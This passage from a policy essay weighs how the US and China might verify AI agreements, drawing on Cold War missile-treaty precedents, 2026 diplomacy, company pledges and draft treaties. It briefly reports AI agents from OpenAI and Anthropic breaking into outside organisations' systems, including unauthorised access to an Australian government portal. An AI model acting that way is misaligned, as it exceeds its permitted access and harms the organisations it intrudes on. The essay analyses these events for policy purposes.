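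Most of the sites belong to companies. The Hercules plant in Utah was private too, but it made missile motors for the American government, whereas a commercial data centre may hold the work of thousands of customers who have nothing to do with an agreement. Chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei might have to change their products, and factories in several countries would have to admit inspectors. Shavit expects some of the firms' interests to help. Companies have their own reasons to buy much of the same security hardware, since customers already want proof that a cloud provider cannot copy their data and developers want to protect expensive models from theft. They have less reason to accept the running costs. Shavit thought firms would comply much more readily if checks added 1 per cent to the cost of training than if they added 20 per cent, and the actual figure will depend on how much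 it costs to check a transcript.

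## 2026: what the United States, China and the AI companies have agreed

By the end of 2025, researchers had proposed AI versions of all five measures used in the missile treaties. During 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to build a rudimentary version of one, a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Some companies promised more, and regulators in Europe and California began collecting reports that neither Washington nor Beijing has offered the other.

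### Four months to a first conversation

The two countries held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Fudan University traces the idea to the presidents' meeting in San Francisco in November 2023. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States and treated AI as a security problem, while China treated the talks more as a way of steadying the relationship, as it had with climate talks. More than two years then passed without another round, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called remarkable given the pace of AI.

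President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced on 19 May that they had agreed to hold talks between the two governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who would lead for the United States, explained his willingness to talk by saying he doubted there would be any discussions if China were ahead in the technology, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

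Quartz (2026) reported that Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and that he expected meetings within four to eight weeks. In July the two sides had still not agreed on the attendees, location or agenda, though China was asking for technical rather than political talks. The first exchange took place in New York on 20 September, four months after the announcement, during trade talks between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the AI exchange in one sentence. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese commerce ministry called the exchange the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism.

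Responsibility for the AI talks had therefore moved from security officials to tariff negotiators. This may help, because Scott Bessent and He Lifeng meet often, but it also means that a dispute over chip exports could disrupt the talks.

### Two September texts

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The AI passages nearly match. Both governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

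The White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and reported that the two leaders had agreed on the term (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout and includes no agreement on a name. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, while Beijing expected it "in" November. These differences are minor, but they show that the two sides had not signed a common text.

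Neither government defined an "incident". Stan (2026) noted this about the American version in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In New York the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, without settling who decides which incidents qualify. Berkowitz (2026) added in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would tell the other.

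American officials also limited where the talks could lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Daley expected this attitude from a country with a large lead, and it rules out most forms of data exchange for now. Trump was more ambitious about nuclear weapons during the same visit, urging three-way arms control talks with China and Russia, according to Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

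### The channel beside the hotline

Some commentators have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The 1963 hotline agreement specified what line to build and each government's obligations, whereas each government has made public one sentence about the AI channel. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two countries were establishing. He expected it to let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

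That purpose is closer to the purpose of the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, which listed events the two governments had to report immediately. Nothing published in 2026 requires the United States or China to report anything.

A definition would be hard to write. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an agent built by OpenAI gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June. Washington might reasonably have considered this none of China's business. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing would have wanted to know quickly whether the American government was behind the break-in, and Washington would have wanted its denial to be believed. Both sides would gain from a warning in that case, so a first definition could cover AI systems that act against the other country's networks without their operators' permission.

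Even that narrow duty would be weaker than the 1971 one. Accidental nuclear explosions are rare and hard to mistake, whereas governments routinely break into each other's computers. A government could launch a deliberate attack and report it as an accident, and the other side would have little way to tell.

In 1971 the US and Soviet governments each owned the weapons they had promised to report on. By contrast, private companies run most of the leading AI systems in the United States, so the US government can warn Beijing about an incident only if a company has noticed it and reported it.

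### Human control, by one side's account

In the same speech Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Unlike data exchange under the missile treaties, this would not involve either side declaring what models or chips it has. It could still be useful groundwork, like the 1958 scientists' conference on detecting nuclear tests, because two governments that test models in the same way could compare results. They may hold back the most useful tests, since a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon has to describe part of how to build it.

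Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The first condition is broader, since it covers any military decision rather than only major actions.

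In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for cooperation against safety risks and for AI to remain "under human control", without mentioning the armed forces. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, found no mention of the military understanding in any written statement from the talks. Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, but it is hard to hold China to the pledge until Beijing confirms it.

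Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) in The Epoch Times. But Euronews' headline on the day of the meeting was *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two reports are consistent if Trump wants rules that Washington and Beijing set for themselves, with no international body to enforce them.

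The Shenzhen understanding came closer to a limit than anything else the two governments produced in 2026, and it would be among the hardest to verify. A satellite photograph can show a missile launch but not whether an officer or a program ordered it. That evidence would be in the records of a military command system, which no government would willingly open to a rival, so inspection would fail Coe and Vaynman's security condition almost at once. The two sides would also have to agree on which actions are major and how much a person must do to count as involved, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in some sense. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

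The pledge may have some value anyway, since neither army wants a program to start a war by mistake. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could rely on AI advice unless someone first defines which decisions people must make. He added that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error would start or prolong a war.

### The year on the scale

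| 2026 | What happened | Nearest verification measure |
|---|---|---|
| May | Leaders agree in Beijing to hold AI talks | None |
| 20 September | First talks, in New York | None |
| 25–26 September | Both governments announce a regular dialogue and an incident channel | Notification, with no duty to notify |
| 10 November | Bessent expects to exchange testing methods | None, though it could prepare for later checks |
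| 19 November | Understanding on human control of military AI, by Bessent's account | None (a possible limit, with no way to check it) |

Neither country has declared any chips, data centres or training runs to the other. They have set no limits on computing or model capabilities, so inspectors would have nothing to check even if either side admitted them. Each can already watch the other's data centres by satellite, but unlike Washington and Moscow in 1972, they have not promised to leave those satellites alone or to avoid hiding buildings from them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation would be a mistake.

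Some of the year's events made data exchange harder. Days before Shenzhen, the United States tightened its chip controls again, and the new rules covered Chinese firms that rent computing power in data centres abroad. China threatened to retaliate (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said that Chinese firms were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. Licences give Washington a rough record of the American chips in China, but it has no record of Chinese ones. The more of its own chips China makes, the more a register of chips would depend on what Beijing chose to declare.

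George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the United States and China might want to begin with something relatively easy, which could build trust. But he was talking about farm goods, and gave AI and chip controls as examples of the contentious issues. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

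### What the companies promised

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", two months after an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate how fast it moved, and governments would cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it, the Indian news agency ANI reported that month. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", which endorsed Amodei's position but did not commit xAI to it. Amodei thought regulation would need cooperation between the United States and China, and also wanted to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power. Each government at first suspected a trick to help the other, according to ChinaTechNews. Trump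 called the fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to benefit the United States.

Having an evaluator work inside a laboratory every day is a form of continuous monitoring, the last measure on the scale. The companies started with this measure, which the missile treaties reached only at the end. They could do so because the evaluators work for neither a rival company nor a rival state, which removes most of the security problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. For the same reason, the arrangement does little to reassure China. The American monitors at Votkinsk reported to the US government and had a treaty right to be there, whereas a company that invites evaluators can ask them to leave.

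The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September, applies to more firms. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court could enforce it. An auditor can usefully check whether a company follows its own rules, but the accord does not give the findings to another government. No Chinese company signed it.

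Still, the companies could test methods that governments might need later, as Shavit suggested in 2023. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI could learn how much access they need to confirm what a training run did, and which records a company considers too sensitive to show. For this to help with a treaty, the evaluators would have to publish what they learned, at least in outline.

### What companies must report at home

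The European Union's AI Act already requires some disclosure. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute, or after the developer learns that it will. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents without undue delay.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The largest developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

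The European notice resembles the advance notice of a launch under the missile treaties, except that a developer may send it after the event. The US–China channel has no equivalent of the incident reports, for which legislators have had to define an incident and set a deadline. Diplomats could use those definitions as a starting text.

### Could these reports serve as a first data exchange?

Companies already file these reports, which gives them an advantage over any treaty proposal. A government could formally declare a figure, as Moscow did with its missile totals in 1979, by passing on a summary of its companies' reports, such as how many models had crossed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the past year. It would not have to reveal any company's methods. But Washington could not do this on its own authority today, because the American reports go to state governments, and California may forward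 them but does not have to.

The reports also omit the information a rival would most want. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so a secret government project would never appear in the reports. None of the three laws requires a developer to list its chips or their locations, which inspectors would need to know.

If the owner of the 100,000-chip site in the example reported three models of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each, the reports would account for less than a quarter of the site's computing that year. They would have to account for 92 per cent to rule out another run of that size.

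Beijing would also have to offer something in return. China requires providers of public chatbots to register their models with the Cyberspace Administration, but the review largely concerns what the chatbots may say. Neither side would learn much about the other's most capable systems from an exchange of American risk reports for Chinese content filings.

The European register may be the more promising place to begin, because the AI Act applies to any company that sells a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission could therefore receive notices from both American and Chinese developers under the same rules, and it could publish yearly totals for each country without either government's agreement. The totals would omit Chinese companies that stayed out of the European market and any model that a developer kept for itself.

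Incident reports could help Washington and Beijing sooner than any of this, because a government would learn from them what to send through the channel. The main difficulty is the reporting deadlines. If an American company's AI agent broke into the network of a Chinese power company and nobody's life was in immediate danger, California's law would give the developer 15 days to report it, and the state would then have to decide whether to tell Washington. By then Beijing might already have retaliated.

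## Is there time to go step by step?

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is roughly equivalent to the 1971 agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised to warn each other of nuclear accidents. They took another 17 years to put inspectors at each other's missile bases. At that rate, inspectors would reach American and Chinese data centres in about 2043.

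### Two clocks

The first INF inspections began 16 years after the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, and START I entered into force 22 years after SALT I. Missiles changed in that time, but slowly enough for negotiators to keep up. The SS-20s that American inspectors counted in 1988 were the same missiles the two sides had been arguing about since the start of the decade.

AI changes faster. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates fall in between.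 The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time at 4.2 months, using a stricter 80 per cent success rate. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of AI Futures, a forecasting group, put it at 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

The Soviet Union took 22 months to go from accepting inspection in Stockholm to receiving the first INF inspectors. If AI time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow about 45-fold in that period, for example from one-hour tasks to tasks that take more than a working week. This estimate depends heavily on the doubling time.

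| Interval | Growth if doubling takes 89 days | 4 months | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty signed to first inspections (7 months) | 5-fold | 3-fold | 2-fold |
| Stockholm to first INF inspections (22 months) | 185-fold | 45-fold | 11-fold |
| START I signed to entry into force (40 months) | 14,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 75-fold |

Nobody can extend the trend in AI task length over the 16 years it took to get from SALT I to the first inspections, because a four-month doubling time would turn a one-hour task into one of 32 billion years. METR already warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, and it can say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has reached at least that length. A correction in March 2026 also cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

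Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will advance. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees about a 30 per cent chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human help by 2027, and a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028 (The Decoder, *Anthropic co-founder maps out...*, 2026). Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI automating AI research run from 2028 to 2033. At the slow end, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) said 2047.

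If the panel is right, there is only just enough time to repeat the whole 22-year sequence. But the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Governments may also need checks long before AI meets such a demanding definition. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems, although neither company's models had come close to meeting that definition.

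### What waiting costs the inspector

Time horizons show how quickly the risks might grow, while the falling amount of computing needed to train models affects whether anyone could check an agreement at all. Scher and colleagues report that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold each year. To keep the same limit on what people can build, monitors would therefore have to lower the size of the smallest cluster they watch by about two-thirds every year.

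Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably fairly easy to find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think it may become quite difficult below 100. If the cluster size that matters falls threefold each year, an agreement that only had to cover clusters of 10,000 chips when talks began would have to cover clusters of 1,000 about 25 months later and clusters of 100 after about 50 months.

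A single discovery could shorten the time available. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Chips also spread while governments negotiate. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If someone trains a dangerous model before an agreement exists, the parties have to control the use of that model as well as the training of new ones, which takes more intrusive checks.

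The missile talks had a similar problem. The two sides could probably have monitored a MIRV test ban from a distance, but only before they finished testing, and by 1972 the United States was already fitting MIRVs to its missiles.

### Confidence first

The gradualists want the United States and China to get used to talking before they try to make binding agreements. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, propose regular meetings between technical officials about a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with making weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would make concessions in return for the other's actions. Limits on releasing models might come up later, but only after gradual confidence-building had restored a minimum of trust. They base this approach on the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and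 Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments already wanted that and negotiated only when and how to say it.

Sheehan (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment essay *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls for "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did, and binding agreements would be a bonus. Sheehan would share safety methods even with an adversary if they made a model, say, 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. Sheehan considers trust between the two governments unrealistic and unnecessary. Talks can, however, build confidence that the other side understands the technology and its risks, because officials who have thought hard about a danger usually show it in conversation.

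MacCarthy and Schonander make trust a condition for limits, but the two sides agreed the INF Treaty while each still doubted the other's intentions. Sheehan's version is easier to defend because it doesn't rely on trust leading to inspection. But a government can understand a risk and still take it to get ahead, and conversation reveals nothing about a hidden data centre. Sheehan concedes that the approach might prove insufficient and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly, but doesn't say what would let them do so.

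Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) gives a reason for going slowly that has little to do with trust. It expects the process to take at least one to two years because neither government has an institution with both the skill to test advanced models and the authority to act on the results. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing models but cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director after four days. The nearest Chinese counterpart is a network of institutes that does not test models itself, although some of its members do. It is therefore unclear who would carry out an order from both presidents.

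This is a serious obstacle that the Pentagon did not face in 1988, because it already employed most of the people it needed. It is a reason to start building agencies, but it does not justify delaying agreements until confidence has grown. Each government could do most of that work alone. The US Department of Energy, for example, has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, and Asia Society suggests that weapons of this kind may be the easiest subject for an early technical exchange.

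### Inspectors from the first day

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would put nearly all the measures in place at once. Their draft treaty gives each country 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared buildings and hand over a register of locations and serial numbers, to be updated every 90 days. Moving chips would require approval and 14 days' notice. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve in writing any training run of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP before it could start. No missile treaty gave inspectors that power. American monitors could check what left the Votkinsk plant, but they had no say in whether it built a missile.

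The draft's timetable follows from how long each cluster would need to reach the banned level of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

| Chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Monitored by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

These times assume that each chip works two and a half times as fast as in the earlier examples. At sites of most sizes, monitors would arrive at about the time the owner could finish a forbidden run. Owners of the largest sites could finish one within hours, so monitors would need to already be there when the treaty took effect.

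Continuous monitoring would thus begin about four months before the formal data exchange. Inspectors would still need a list of sites, but for the largest ones it could come from the other side's satellites and spies, since intelligence agencies probably know where those are. The owner's declaration matters more for small clusters.

The provision for inspecting suspicious sites looks too weak for such a strict treaty. A government can ask for an inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council must first agree unanimously, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Stockholm Document of 1986 gave the host no such veto.

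The INF Treaty shows that two rivals can go from no inspectors to inspections at 161 sites within two years, so skipping steps is not unrealistic in itself. But the draft relies on much preparation before it takes effect, when each country would track clusters above 1,000 chips, prepare buildings to receive other clusters, and train staff. Scher and colleagues also accept that the political will does not exist yet.

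They therefore include a gradual route in an appendix, which they call hypothetical and do not recommend. It would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. The second stage would add secure channels, yearly confidential disclosures about the most consequential systems and the data centres that run them, and notice of large training runs. In the third, the two governments would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The fourth would be the full treaty. This order is close to that of the US–Soviet missile agreements, and none of the stages has a date. The main difference from the Brookings plan is that each stage prepares for a treaty, which MacCarthy and Schonander say the parties should not aim for.

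### A small system that can grow

Baker would begin with an incomplete system and give it legal powers that governments could later use to close the gaps. The test-ban monitoring network is the clearest example of building verification before a treaty takes effect. The 1996 treaty called for the network to be ready when the treaty took effect. The treaty never has, but states can host sensors on their own territory without a treaty in force, and the network works. The organisation that runs it allotted roughly four-fifths of its 2020 budget of about $130 million to verification.

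Nobody can detect a training run from abroad the way a seismic station can detect an explosion in another country, so most AI instruments would have to go inside the data centres they were meant to check, with the owner's consent. The two governments could still prepare much of the rest separately before an agreement, including national chip registers, trained inspectors and tested equipment. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large-scale AI development in data centres would cost about as much as the IAEA's nuclear inspections, or less.

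The IAEA also waited about twenty years to use its legal power to take environmental samples. Even a strong system can be slow. Baker reports that for 2021 the IAEA had not finished evaluating whether undeclared nuclear work existed in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted both its standard agreement and the Additional Protocol. Some delay may be tolerable there, because enriching uranium for a bomb takes a long time. A system for AI would have to reach a judgement within weeks, because the largest sites can finish a training run in that time.

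### Instruments before inspectors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University would change the order of the steps instead of the speed. They would rely mainly on a worldwide monitoring network that draws on electricity use, chip exports, patterns in cloud services and whatever data companies volunteer. Inspectors would come second, visiting the largest sites routinely and responding when the network found something odd. An unexplained burst of computing would trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government had to accuse another. They point out that states have rarely demanded challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful protector. An automatic trigger would also bypass the veto in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

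They base the order on their database of arms control treaties, in which international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states do when they inspect each other. This shows that such bodies rely on instruments, but not that the instruments came first. The IAEA's cameras and seals watch material that states had already declared and inspectors had already measured. The test-ban network is a better precedent because it has run for years without an on-site inspection.

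Scher and colleagues propose nearly the opposite order. They want inspectors to have physical access from the start because they think no instrument can yet reliably show what a chip is doing. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that could withstand a state cheating in secret, and they knew of no significant progress in the year or so after that estimate. The Uppsala network avoids this problem by measuring coarser things, such as electricity use. Those data can show that a large site exists or has suddenly become busy, but not what it is computing, and a state that was cheating would not volunteer them. The network would probably work well as an alarm, but someone would still have to inspect the site.

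### Agreements that moved fast

The INF Treaty is the closest precedent for a fast agreement between equals. Two other cases also moved quickly, but for reasons that are harder to copy.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991. It gave Iraq 15 days to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The first IAEA inspectors began work in mid-May, so declaration and inspection both came within six weeks. Iraq had no choice, since it had been defeated and the ban on its oil exports would last until it complied. Even so, it kept hiding weapons and obstructing inspectors for years, and in 1998 the dispute ended in an American and British bombing campaign. The United States and China can't force inspections on each other this way, although together they might force them on a smaller country that refused to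 join.

The Iran deal took longer than the INF Treaty's 22 months. Iran and six powers reached an interim accord on 24 November 2013 and a full agreement in July 2015. Implementation followed on 16 January 2016. At a four-month doubling time, those 26 months would cover about 6.5 doublings. But under the interim accord, Iran froze parts of its nuclear programme in return for limited sanctions relief, and the IAEA began checking the freeze in January 2014, while negotiators were still working on the full agreement.

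The accord could start so quickly because the IAEA was already inspecting Iran's declared plants. By Baker's account, the final deal added only one new kind of monitoring, a channel through which Iran had to report and seek approval for a wide range of nuclear-related purchases. The other measures were mostly ordinary IAEA methods, used more often or in more kinds of facility. Iran also had a strong reason to agree, because it wanted the sanctions lifted. But the United States left the deal in 2018.

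In each case the methods and many of the trained people existed before the political decision. INF inspectors used tape measures and X-ray scanners, and the IAEA sent people who had inspected nuclear plants for years. An AI agreement would require new ways of measuring what it limits, developed under a deadline, unless it at first covered only what inspectors can already do, such as counting chips and checking that nobody had added fast cables between them.

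The interim accord also suggests a way to avoid waiting for a complete agreement. The United States and China could freeze something simple that they can already check, as SALT I did with missile silos in 1972, while they negotiate the rest. The nearest equivalent would be a freeze on building very large data centres. Satellites could detect new construction, but the freeze would not limit what could be trained in existing centres.

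### Slowing AI to gain time

If AI advances too fast for step-by-step diplomacy, governments could try to slow it down. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that safety research now lacks time more than it lacks chips, energy or money, and that the two governments could provide more of it. A moderate slowdown would make a large difference. If AI time horizons doubled every eight months instead of every four, they would grow about 7-fold in 22 months instead of 45-fold.

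A slowdown is difficult because each side has to believe the other is slowing down too. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A verified slowdown could meet his objection, but it would require some of the verification that the slowdown was meant to give the two sides time to develop.

Some kinds of pause could partly solve the timing problem. A six-month pause limits what either side can gain by cheating, so the other might accept rougher checks than it would for a permanent limit. One country can also stop alone and hope the other follows, as the Soviet Union did with nuclear tests in 1985. The United States kept testing, but American scientists used the Soviet pause to install seismometers near Semipalatinsk. A company's pause lasts only until the company is satisfied. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training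 after the break-ins of 2026, and the Center for American Progress notes that they had largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards.

The Center for American Progress proposed that the September talks define a "genuine security threat", as distinct from commercial competition, starting with a narrow definition that the two sides could widen later. Chinese state television had called for the same distinction a few weeks earlier, so this was one of the few points on which the two sides might have agreed. The governments announced an incident channel and a further exchange, but published no definition. Without one, they have no agreement on what kind of event would trigger a slowdown.

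### When an early system fails

Another objection to moving early is that a hasty system might miss a violation and make governments give up on verification. The IAEA's history suggests otherwise, since governments gave the agency more powers after its inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

US–Soviet history is less encouraging. American critics used doubts about Soviet yields to resist ratifying the 1974 test limit, and disputes over encrypted missile data helped discredit SALT II. The difference is probably who was under suspicion. Most IAEA members wanted to catch Iraq and could agree on stronger rules. In SALT II, the suspect was the only other party and had to consent to any improvement. A US–China agreement would be more like SALT II. Daley warns that opponents of such an agreement could present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it.

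The IAEA could also learn from its mistake because Iraq still had no bomb when the mistake came to light. If an early system for verifying AI agreements missed a training run, the owner might have copied the model by the time anyone found out.

Neither point shows that having no system would be better. A government can reduce the danger by saying in advance what its early system can and cannot detect. The test-ban network, for example, would lose little credibility if it missed a blast far below the size it was designed to detect. Daley proposes a similar approach for AI, in which independent teams would attack a proposed method under conditions agreed beforehand and others would repeat the tests. The organisers would then publish the range of uncertainty but keep the evasion techniques secret.

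Trials of this kind also take time. Daley cites an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later put into the 1996 test-ban treaty. Their work shows that experts can do preparatory work before governments agree, but Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, with methods that the testers can revise, starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. The trial runs of 1988 and 1989 are a better guide to the pace. In December 1987, Washington and Moscow agreed to measure each other's nuclear explosions, and they had done so by September 1988.

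### Rules that go out of date

Inspection rules can also become outdated. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 procedures still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. START I, which had 124 definitions, took nine years to negotiate, and an AI treaty written as slowly would describe machines no longer in use.

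Scher and colleagues try to solve this by separating small changes from large ones. The head of their treaty's technical body could lower a training limit immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval. Larger revisions would need an amendment, which the Executive Council could adopt at any time if all its members agreed. A review conference would assess how the treaty was working every three years, compared with every five under the NPT, though Scher and colleagues concede that even three may be too long. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after three years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would produce a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at the start, more than GPT-4 took.

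The emergency power is fast enough, but its weakness is the veto. Whichever country would lose more from a tighter limit could wait 30 days for that limit to lapse. Negotiators could reverse the default by writing the reductions into the treaty, so that the limit fell threefold every year unless both countries agreed to stop it. The missile treaties contain simpler scheduled changes. SALT II lowered its ceiling on a fixed date, and the INF Treaty cut its inspection quotas in stages.

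If the limit kept falling, small clusters would soon become a problem. After two years the limit would be about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which 16 unmonitored H100s could reach in about ten weeks. The parties would have to register even smaller groups of chips, and Scher and colleagues already expect 16 to be hard to enforce. This is one reason they want to ban some AI research as well as large training runs. If nobody finds better methods, the limits don't go out of date. They think the research ban could be verified because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and checks for unfamiliar methods in permitted training runs.

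Restrictions on research would be far harder to verify than a chip count. A researcher can work out a better training method on paper, and a government that wanted to keep the work secret could choose whom inspectors met. Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea. Daley instead accepts that training compute is a useful measure only for the near term. If so, the parties would have to keep changing what they monitor.

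Rules about objects last longer than rules about computations. Chips in a declared building can be counted the same way whatever training method their owner uses, so a register of chips would need less revision than a limit on training runs. The parties would mainly have to lower the cluster size at which registration is required.
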